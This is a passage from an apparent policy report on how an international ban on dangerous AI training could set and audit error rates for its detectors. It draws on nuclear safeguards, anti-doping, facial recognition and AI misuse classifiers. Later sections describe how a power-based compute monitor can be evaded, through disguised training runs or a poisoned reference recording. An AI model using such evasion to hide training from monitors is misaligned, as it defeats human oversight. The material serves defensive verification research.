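If a violation could kill everyone, *B* becomes so large that almost any suspicion passes the threshold. Suppose a violation has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. A strike would certainly prevent it, but would kill 1,000 people whether or not the target was guilty. Striking a real violator would then save 800 million lives on average, and the threshold would be 1 in 800,000. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the enforcer should strike every site, even those that Rahman and Tajdari's detector did not flag, because not being flagged lowers the probability of a violation only to about 1 in 88,000.

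In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores how far such reasoning might take a society. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would not save civilisation, so the state would have to stop them beforehand.

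Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would classify each person's activity and send suspicious footage to an official, who could ask for an explanation or send someone to investigate. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's income. Without it, governments might imprison anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. Bostrom expects the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if several cities had already been destroyed.

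He describes what governments might do but doesn't say overall whether they should. The 1% threshold is more cautious about imprisoning people than a simple comparison of harms would be. If an attack would kill a million people and a wrongful imprisonment were as bad as a death, that comparison would put the threshold at about one in a million.

Bostrom's argument for surveillance is also mainly about dangers from individuals. For dangers from states, he thinks the remedy is stronger global governance, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse. He mentions AI as a technology that might create dangers from states. A government that hid a training run would presumably control its own surveillance system, so watching its citizens would not expose the run.

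### What happens when both mistakes can be catastrophic

The calculation for the strike assumed that it would always work and could not start a war. Relaxing those assumptions changes the threshold enormously:

| Assumptions about the strike | *C* (lives) | *B* (lives) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always prevents the catastrophe | 1,000 | 800 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| It removes only a tenth of the risk | 1,000 | 80 million | 1 in 80,000 |
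| It also has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion | 10 million | 70 million | 1 in 8 |
| The chance of war is 5% | 50 million | 30 million | 5 in 8 |

A strike might remove only a tenth of the risk because the developers had copies elsewhere or could rebuild. This alone hardly weakens the argument, since the enforcer would still be justified in attacking when the chance of a violation was only 1 in 80,000, and almost anyone would meet that threshold. The possibility of war matters much more because it increases the harm of a mistaken attack and reduces the benefit of attacking a real violator. If the chance of war were 8%, attacking would do no good on average even if the enforcer were certain of the violation.

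Someone who favours acting early could reply that extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all future generations. If extinction counted as 100 times worse, the threshold with a 1% chance of war would fall from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 800. This reply is weaker if the war might also end civilisation. It also makes the decision depend on how much future people count, which governments are unlikely to agree on.

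An enforcer would do better to choose an action that could not start a war. Pausing a declared data centre or sending inspectors does far less harm if the target is innocent, so a small probability of catastrophe can justify either step. The risk of extinction is therefore a much stronger argument for mild, reversible measures than for attacks.

### Waiting for better evidence

The decision rule compares acting now with never acting, but the enforcer can often investigate first. If a flagged site has a 3.1% probability of a violation, and stopping a violator is worth 99 times the cost of a wrongful action, *C*, then acting immediately has an average value of 2.1 times *C*.

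Suppose a second, independent check would flag 90% of violators and 1% of innocent sites, but there is a 10% chance that the violator will finish before the result arrives. Waiting, and acting only if the second check also raises a flag, is worth 2.5 times *C* on average, before subtracting the expense of the check. Waiting is therefore better, even though the evidence already justifies acting. Acting immediately would be better if the chance of being too late were above about 23%.

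Kaplow points out that the decision to investigate further should depend on how much searching it would take, as well as on how strong the evidence is. An enforcer might pursue a weak lead if a single document would settle it, and drop a stronger one if settling it would require searching an entire company.

Bostrom worries that a dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build. A government might therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since later leaders could switch it on for their own purposes. An AI enforcer with the power to shut down any data centre in the world would pose a similar danger, which should be considered before creating one.

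### Probabilities too small to measure

If stopping a violator does 99 times as much good as a wrongful action does harm, an enforcer is justified in acting on a flag from Rahman and Tajdari's detector when more than about 1 site in 3,200 is in violation. Nobody knows whether the true base rate is above that. The thresholds of 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 800,000 are even less useful, because no evidence about AI violations could tell such small probabilities apart. A mistake in the model of the risk, or a false report planted by a rival, could easily be more likely than the danger itself.

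An official who is unsure of the base rate may still have reason to act. If the official thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200. A flag then raises the probability of a violation to 14%, well above the 1% threshold. Ignoring the danger because nobody can measure it would mean assuming the lower figure is correct.

But in that calculation, nearly all of the 14% comes from the more pessimistic guess. An enforcer could use the same reasoning to justify almost any attack by giving some weight to a frightening enough estimate. It would be safer to require evidence about the particular target before taking severe action, and to use the pessimistic guess as a reason to investigate more sites.

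### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every enforcer used a sensible threshold, having many of them would make a wrongful attack more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value with a random error, so a harmful action happens if any one of them overestimates its value badly enough. In a larger group, the most favourable estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

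In the earlier MAIM example, five rivals each had a 5% chance of attacking by mistake, so the chance that at least one would do so was 23%. With ten enforcers whose errors are independent, the chance is 40%, even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Enforcers could share their evidence, vote, or let one of them decide. If they cannot communicate, each should ask whether it would still act if it knew all the others had decided not to. This means requiring a larger apparent benefit when more parties are able to act.

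The table shows how voting would work if each of the ten also had a 70% chance of recognising a real violation, again independently:

| Enforcers who must agree | Chance of acting against an innocent target | Chance of acting against a real violator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.0003% | 85% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 3% |

Requiring three of the ten members to agree removes nearly all the wrongful actions and adds almost no missed violations, but requiring all ten lets nearly every violator escape. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same curse in reverse, because any one member can now block a good action by mistake. Their example is vetoes in the UN Security Council, although some of those reflect national interests rather than honest errors. In a treaty between only two powers, requiring both to consent would let the accused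 block any action against itself.

Voting helps much less if the enforcers share their sources, since one false report could mislead all ten. A vote also restrains only those who accept the result, and a government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore it.

Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from individuals who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes this concession as evidence against their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action too strongly for other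 reasons.

Ellsberg's example supports letting individuals reveal information but does little to support letting them launch attacks. An AI treaty could likewise let any member or employee start an investigation alone, but require several members to approve coercive action.

### Automatic action or approval by people

Approval takes time, while an automatic system could stop a job within seconds. How much that speed matters depends on how soon the job becomes dangerous, which may be long after it becomes illegal. A large site could pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within hours, but the resulting model might not be able to do anything catastrophic. If the verifier could find and delete the model, a decision the next day might be soon enough, unless the operator had already copied the model to a hidden site.

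Automatic enforcement also repeats its mistakes quickly. In the earlier example, a week's halt at 306 innocent sites wasted about $100 million of computing. A one-day pause would waste about $15 million, which might be acceptable for stopping a dangerous project, but an automatic missile strike on every flagged site would be indefensible.

Human approval helps only if reviewers can disagree with the software. Employees played some part in thousands of the wrongful fraud findings in Michigan. Officials who approve every flag delay action without protecting anyone. Reviewers need evidence that the detector did not use, and enough time to examine it.

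Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that work only with the permission of several independent parties, each of which sees only the information it needs. In one version of his imagined system, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities receive it if at least ten think it deserves investigation. Ten votes out of 100 is a low threshold, but meeting it leads only to an inquiry. A much larger share should have to agree before anyone uses force.

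A treaty could combine the two approaches. Software would automatically pause a suspicious job and save its progress so that an innocent operator could resume it. The pause would end after a day unless a panel extended it, and any more destructive action would need the panel's approval first. The negotiators would have to settle what happens if the panel cannot agree. If the pause then lapses, a few members could let a violator resume work by refusing to vote for an extension, but if it continues, they could keep an innocent rival shut down indefinitely.

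## How do existing regimes set their error rates?

Nuclear inspectors, anti-doping agencies, British police forces and AI companies already search for violations among large numbers of innocent cases, and each has had to decide how many false alarms to tolerate. All four set a low limit on the false-positive rate and then detect as many violations as they can within it, much as Neyman and Pearson recommended, but they choose their limits for different reasons.

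### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA checks that governments do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

The IAEA bases its detection targets on a "significant quantity", which it defines in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) as roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

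The IAEA also sets a target for how quickly it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium oxide, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran in a letter (IAEA, 2025). A state that already had the material in metal form could make bomb parts before then, so the goal is a compromise between speed and the burden of constant inspection.

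Inspectors can't measure every container, so they also need a target detection probability, usually 20%, 50% or 90%. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, so a state would have to empty four to take a significant quantity. By the IAEA's formula, inspectors must open 6 containers for a 20% chance of picking an empty one, 16 for a 50% chance and 44 for a 90% chance. The real detection rate is lower if their instruments sometimes fail to detect missing material.

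The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm probability of about 1% per statistical test. It chooses this figure in advance to limit how many discrepancies its staff must investigate. The figure therefore reflects workload more than harm to innocent states, which is reasonable when the first consequence of an alarm is a recount.

Under its original inspection rules, developed between 1988 and 1995, the IAEA treated every state as though it might already have the equipment to make a weapon. Since the early 2000s, it has also drawn up plans for individual states. If the agency has concluded from all its information that a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can inspect some sites there less intensively. In Bayesian terms, those countries have lower prior odds of a violation.

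### When is plutonium missing?

At plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, the IAEA tests whether the books balance. The difference between what should be there and what the operator finds is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 30 kilograms. It adds 400, ships out 395 and finds 26 left at the end. The MUF is 30 + 400 − 395 − 26 = 9 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity.

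Material unaccounted for (MUF) of 9 kilograms might still be a measurement error. The IAEA expects the balance at a plant of this kind to have a standard deviation, the typical size of the error, of about 1%, or 4 kilograms of the 400 that pass through the plant. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, the MUF will exceed 2.33 standard deviations only 1% of the time. The alarm threshold is therefore 9.3 kilograms, and a MUF of 9 kilograms does not trigger an alarm.

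If the state really had taken 8 kilograms, the alarm would sound only if measurement errors added another 1.3 kilograms or more. The chance of that is 37%. At the same false-alarm rate, the result depends heavily on the size of the plant:

| Plutonium processed in a year | Standard deviation | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 95% |
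| 400 kg | 4 kg | 9.3 kg | 37% |
| 4,000 kg | 40 kg | 93 kg | 1.7% |

At the largest plant, the test is hardly better than picking 1% of balances at random. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 kilograms at the middle plant would raise the detection rate to 90%, but 24% of balances with no diversion would then set off the alarm. The IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and unannounced visits, and looks for losses that accumulate over several years.

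Compute accounting would have the same problem, because a training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would use just under 1% of a month's chip-hours at a data centre with 100,000 chips. If the accounting error had a standard deviation of 1% and the verifier accepted a 1% false-alarm rate, a single monthly balance would detect such a run only 9% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would require a standard deviation of about 0.27%.

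### From an anomaly to non-compliance

A failed balance is at first only a discrepancy, which the operator may be able to explain. A significant discrepancy counts as a possible anomaly, which the IAEA defines as an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. Examples include tampering with a camera and refusing to admit inspectors. Non-compliance means that a state has violated its obligations. The IAEA's Board of Governors, whose members are governments, decides this by a vote rather than a statistical test.

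Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June, and on 9 September voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report it to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council.

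The June finding was based on Iran's refusal to provide access and reports, not on proof that it had diverted uranium. Iran's ambassador replied that the military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Whether or not that was true, the strikes disrupted monitoring as well as damaging the plants. In November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but not let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A coalition that bombed one suspicious data centre could similarly lose its inspectors' access to all the others.

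The IAEA can also leave a case undecided. According to the EEAS's 2026 *EU statement agenda item 5c*, the agency had concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, and was still evaluating the evidence for another 63 states with the necessary agreements. An AI verifier would need a similar "undecided" category, or it would have to treat every unresolved case as either innocent or guilty.

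The known attempts at serious violation are too few to show whether real detection rates match the 20%, 50% or 90% used in planning. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

### The Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping agencies give more weight to avoiding false accusations, because a ban can end a career. Blood doping increases the amount of oxygen the blood can carry, through transfusions or drugs that may leave the body before a test. The Athlete Biological Passport is used to look for the effects of doping instead of the drug. Software uses an athlete's earlier blood samples to predict a normal range for the next one, much as a signature check compares a chip with its own declared work.

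The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the limits for all sports. The software flags a value outside the range predicted to contain 99% of a clean athlete's results. It can also flag a sequence of values, but only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 clean athletes would produce it. The 1% false-flag rate applies to each marker in each sample, so false flags accumulate over a career. If the errors were independent, an athlete who gave 30 clean samples would have about a 26% chance of at least one flag on a given marker.

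A flag therefore only starts a review. According to the National Law Review, an expert who doesn't know the athlete's name rates the passport as normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely medical condition. Under WADA's *International Standard for Results Management* (2021), three experts must review the passport, agree that doping is likely and write a joint report before officials can issue an "adverse passport finding". The athlete can offer another explanation, such as illness or time at high altitude, and a disciplinary panel decides the case. The panel must be "comfortably satisfied" of guilt, a standard between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

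If each expert independently recognised 80% of doped profiles and mistook 5% of clean ones for doped, all three would flag 51% of the doped profiles and 1 in 8,000 of the clean ones. Real experts look at the same data, so all three probably flag innocent athletes more often than this.

Some lawyers still found the process too uncertain. In the Duke Law Journal, Hailey (2011) criticised the lack of transparency in how officials used the passport to prove violations, and argued that this lack undermined the legitimacy of their findings.

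The passport does not seem to have eliminated blood doping. Researchers who analysed samples from the world athletics championships estimated that 18% of endurance athletes had doped their blood in 2011, the year the sport adopted the passport, and 15% in 2013. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Across all sports, laboratories find banned substances in about 1% of the samples they test. The championship estimates and the laboratory figure cover different groups, but the gap between them suggests that most blood dopers are not caught.

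Because blood doping is so common, most of the software's flags could be correct even if it missed most dopers. If it flagged 20% of doped samples and 1% of clean ones, and 15% of samples were doped, 78% of its flags would be correct.

### Live facial recognition

British police look for much rarer targets. They park vans with cameras in busy streets, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score passes a threshold that the police force chooses.

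London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested facial recognition software with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At a threshold of 0.6, it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 of the other passers-by. The Met has since used a stricter threshold of 0.64.

In use, the false-positive rate has been much lower. The Met scanned more than 3 million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and recorded 10 false alerts, or about 1 in 300,000, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers spoke briefly to six of the ten people and did not stop the other four. A later Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of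 live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts in a year, also from more than 3 million faces.

The same 12 months of deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of the alerts were correct, even though only about 1 face in 3,000 led to an arrest. By Bayes' theorem, alerts are this accurate when the false-positive rate is about a hundredth of the base rate.

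A trial by the British Transport Police shows how much that result depends on where the cameras are. The force scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false-positive rate was about the same as the Met's, but the precision was zero. At the Met's rate, scanning that many faces would have led to more than 100 arrests. Either few people on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed those who did, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of alerts.

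The averages also don't show how errors are distributed among people. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. The second claim is hard to accept unless Black people made up around half of those scanned. If they made up a fifth, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about once in 13,000 times. The software need not be the cause, since a watchlist with many Black faces would give Black passers-by more chances of a false match. Similarly, a few AI operators could receive most of the false flags even if the average rate were low.

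A correct match is not always grounds for an arrest. Police can put people on a watchlist for other reasons, such as checking that they are obeying court orders, and Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's error rate measures whether the software identified the right person, not whether that person had done anything wrong.

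### Classifiers for dangerous misuse

AI companies use classifiers to stop their models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. No outside body sets these classifiers' error rates. Anthropic has published some of its own in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

In tests, its first system reduced the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on its successor, acknowledges that these burdens limited the first system's practical use. Over a month of real traffic, the newer version refused 500 of every million harmless queries (0.05%), compared with the 3,800 per million that the first system added in tests. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs.

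The improvement came partly from running two checks in series. Anthropic explains that the first check, which uses little compute, can have a higher false-positive rate because the exchanges it flags go to a more accurate classifier instead of being refused. If the first check flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second cleared 99% of those, users would see the final false-positive rate of 0.05%.

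Even at that rate, most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 were dangerous and the system caught 95% of those. It would stop 9 or 10 dangerous queries per million and refuse about 500 harmless ones, a precision of 2%. A company can accept this because a refused customer can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas help with a weapon could contribute to many deaths.

Anthropic seems to have tolerated more interruptions for a more capable model. It has said that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and some of the triggers would be correct. If a session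 contained 20 queries and the triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries.

Companies have an unusual advantage in measuring missed violations because they can pay people to attack their own systems. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts against the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Neither the IAEA nor WADA has nearly as many trials, though Anthropic's were not a random sample of real misuse and so do not give a false-negative rate for real users.

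### Which features would an AI ban share?

The four regimes differ most in what a mistake can lead to:

| Regime | Possible harm to an innocent target | Can anyone undo it? | Have the monitored agreed? | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Sanctions or an attack | Sanctions, but not an attack | States sign an agreement | Through later inspections or intelligence, sometimes years later |
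| Biological passport | A ban from sport | Only partly, since lost seasons are gone | Athletes accept the rules in order to compete | Through appeals, confessions and new tests on stored samples |
| Facial recognition | A wrongful stop or arrest | Usually, within minutes or hours | No | An officer checks the person's identity |
| Misuse classifiers | A refused or weaker answer | Yes, almost at once | Users accept the company's terms | Through complaints, reviews and paid attacks |

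An AI ban would have stakes similar to those of nuclear safeguards, and a treaty would also rest on the consent of states. Under MAIM, however, a rival would be monitored without agreeing to it, as pedestrians are by police cameras. Monitoring without consent can cause disputes even when errors are rare. A court upheld the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, but the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) describes continuing objections that the practice lacks clear legal authority and transparency.

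Facial recognition offers the most encouraging statistical precedent, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 300,000 achieved outside the laboratory, well below the 1 in 10,000 that an AI verifier might need. But the police have a photograph of each person they are looking for, and an officer can settle most doubts by asking for identification. A detector of forbidden training has no equivalent reference to match, and re-running suspicious work would take longer than an identity check.

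An AI ban would also share the passport's problem of distinguishing a violation from an unusual but innocent case. Sports officials have an advantage because human blood changes little from one decade to the next. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. They would presumably have to remeasure the error rates each time. Hiring reviewers would also be harder, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

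Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. They recommend a permanent inspectorate that monitors chips continuously and visits sites where it finds anomalies. They want a strong enough anomaly to trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand inspections of a suspect with a powerful ally. The vote on Iran supports their concern about politics, since a majority of the Board could report Iran to the Security Council but could not make the Council act.

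If every alarm automatically triggered an inspection, the system would work only with a false-alarm rate far lower than the IAEA's 1%. A rate of 1% per site per month would lead to 1,200 inspections a year across 10,000 innocent sites. The IAEA can accept 1% because it runs far fewer tests and can often resolve a discrepancy by checking the records.

Of the four regimes, only the misuse classifiers impose a consequence automatically, and it is a refused or weaker answer. In the other three, people decide on arrests, bans and findings of non-compliance. None of the four is a precedent for software that could shut down a data centre or launch an attack by itself.

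## How could error rates be audited when real violations are almost never seen?

If a verifier finds no violations for ten years, either nobody has cheated or its detectors have missed whoever did. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody cheats. A detector that catches 99% of violations would find nothing in about 90% of years, while an unplugged one would find nothing in every year. A year without detections is therefore slightly more likely with the unplugged detector, and a decade without detections is nearly three times as likely. To learn whether the system works, auditors have to test it on cases where they already know the answer.

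### How little a perfect score proves

Auditors can measure the false-positive rate by running a detector on innocent cases and counting the flags. Even if they see none, the true rate may not be zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no flags in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. For large *n*, it is very close to:

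*p* = 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. A detector that flags none of 300 innocent data centres could still have a false-positive rate of 1%.

The rule also works for hours of monitoring. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* raised no alarms in 0.475 hours of declared serving, so the upper limit is 3 divided by 0.475, or the 6.3 alarms an hour given earlier. To show that a busy chip causes less than one false alarm a month, auditors would have to watch it for three months without an alarm.

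To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in a million, auditors would need to test it on 3 million innocent cases and see no flags. If a case is one month of activity at one data centre, collecting that many from 10,000 data centres would take 25 years. If a case is five seconds of readings from one chip, 1,000 chips would provide enough in about four hours.

The four-hour test would prove much less, because readings taken close together are not independent. The monitor flagged about 0.1% of 5,994 idle windows on the test day. If the windows had been independent, the true rate could hardly have been above 0.3%, yet the monitor flagged 9% the next day at the same threshold. Auditors can learn little about how much the rate varies between days from a single day's data, even with thousands of windows, so they should spread their tests over many days, chips and sites.

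Requiring zero false flags would also fail some good detectors. A detector with a true false-flag rate of 1 in 10 million would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false flag in 3 million cases. If it raised exactly one, the auditors would need about 4.7 million cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

The same arithmetic applies to missed violations. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of violations, a verifier would have to see it catch 300 out of 300. No verifier is likely to see that many forbidden training runs unless the ban has failed.

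### Violations that nobody looked for

Missed violations are harder to count than false flags because inspectors normally investigate the sites that a detector flags and seldom learn which unflagged sites had violations. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". It arises in medicine when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on an earlier one.

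Inspectors can correct it by visiting a random sample of unflagged sites. Suppose a detector looks for a fairly common breach, such as running jobs that the operator hasn't declared. Inspectors visit every flagged site and 1 in 20 of the others:

| | Sites | Inspected | Breaches found | Estimated breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 180 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 480 | 6 | 120 |

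The detector probably caught about 60% of breaches. It caught 180, and the random sample revealed six that it had missed. Each of those six represents about 20 at similar sites, so the detector probably missed about 120 in total. Counting only the 186 known breaches would put the detection rate at 97%, which is too high. The 60% estimate is rough because it depends on only six discoveries, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

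The method works much worse for rare violations. Suppose the detector has led inspectors to three forbidden training runs, and they then find none in a random 5% sample of the unflagged sites. There could still be 58 undiscovered violators, which would put the detection rate at 5%. Inspectors would have to visit 63% of the unflagged sites to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of three missed violators.

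Inspectors can do better by concentrating on suspicious sites, such as those with scores just below the threshold or unexplained chip purchases. The estimate stays valid as long as they choose sites at random within each group and record each site's chance of inspection. A violation found at a site with a 1 in 2 chance counts as two, and one found at a site with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100. Inspectors must also use different evidence from the detector's, because a disguise that hides a violation in the power data will also fool inspectors who only re-read that data.

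MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, allows few opportunities for random checks outside declared data centres. It permits "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, but only on credible information, with the consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, and at most 20 times a year in any one country. Even if inspectors could choose all 20 places at random and found nothing, the violation rate among similar places could still be as high as 15% by the rule of three. The draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared data centres, so random checks would be easier to arrange there.

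### Monitors that fail silently

A detector can fail without any visible sign. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that missed all 188 episodes of hidden training because its threshold was too high. It raised no false alarms on declared work, while the working monitor raised one, so an auditor who looked only at false alarms would have preferred the faulty monitor.

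Auditors can expose this fault by planting a known training job. The working monitor flagged every window of undisguised training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them.

Planted training can miss some faults, such as a corrupted reference recording. The monitor's threshold is set so that 5% of the reference windows score above it, so an operator who secretly ran training for a little over 5% of that recording could raise the threshold to the level of training itself. In one test, adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 28 minutes of honest recordings made the monitor miss the best-disguised run completely. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed an audit that planted only undisguised runs.

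Training can also contaminate the recordings from which the monitor learns what normal work looks like. When training made up 7% of the recordings, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It still detected the disguised run at higher levels of contamination, and typically missed it completely only when training made up 60% of the recordings. An audit that planted only a disguised run could therefore have approved a monitor that misses ordinary fine-tuning. Auditors need to plant several kinds of work, including some that closely resembles what the operator has declared.

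These checks were exploratory, and the contaminating data came from the experiment's own runs, but a hostile operator could choose more damaging data. The best protection is for inspectors to control what the chips do while they make the reference recordings. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar problem when they check a warhead by comparing it with a template, because they first have to establish that the template is a real warhead.

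### Blind tests

If the analysts know a planted job is coming, it tests only the sensor. In a blind test, a separate audit office arranges for a declared data centre to run the job at a random time without telling the monitoring team. The office then checks whether the sensor raises a flag, the analysts pass it on and the inspectors reach the right conclusion. If the sensor flags 95% of violations, the analysts pass on 90% of those flags and the inspectors reach the right conclusion in 80% of the cases passed on, the system as a whole catches only about 68% of violations.

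The rule of three also limits what these tests can prove. If the system catches 57 of 60 planted violations, the measured detection rate is 95%, but the true rate could be as low as 88%. Auditors can keep a test job within the training limit by running only the opening hours of a large job. They would need legal permission to exceed the limit. An earlier version of MIRI's treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, could provide it. *Article IV* lets two-thirds of the Executive Council authorise exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations.

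Blind tests might also keep inspectors alert. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, a detector produced 306 false flags for one real violation. Adding 50 planted violations would raise the share of flags that point to a real or planted violation from 0.3% to about 14%. Inspectors would have more reason to take each flag seriously, though some might start to dismiss real violations as tests.

The worst outcome would be an attack on a site that was running a test, so someone who knows the test schedule must be able to stop coercive action without revealing the test to the monitoring team too early. The audit office should also deposit a sealed list of tests with several governments in advance, so that a violator can't claim its forbidden run was one of them.

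Testing the search for hidden sites would be more expensive. A cooperating government could hide clusters of chips in ordinary buildings and see whether foreign intelligence services found them. Scher and colleagues priced 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a decoy with 1,000 would contain about $31 million of chips, although the government could use them for permitted work. Even if the searchers found all ten decoys in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A government in an exercise might also hide its chips less carefully than one whose survival depended on keeping them secret.

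### Attackers and laboratories

Auditors also need red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system in ways its designers did not foresee. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed red-teaming exercises as a subject for future research. Baker and colleagues called for them in 2025, along with pilot projects.

One project has set out to test a verification system by staging attacks on it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, installed at a government-funded research institute and running the institute's own work. Lucid, which builds verification technology, will install devices that check where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The institute will then try to defeat those checks by faking power readings, substituting components and tampering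 with the hardware. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and both have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

That separation matters because a company that chooses its own tests has an incentive to avoid the hard ones. However, Lucid aims only to estimate computing from power use to within 10%, and at a site with 100,000 chips, 10% of a month's capacity is enough for ten training runs at the limit in MIRI's draft. The published targets also set no maximum false alarm rate. Lucid acknowledges that the system will fall short of "treaty-grade" verification, and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling it from 16 chips to 100,000.

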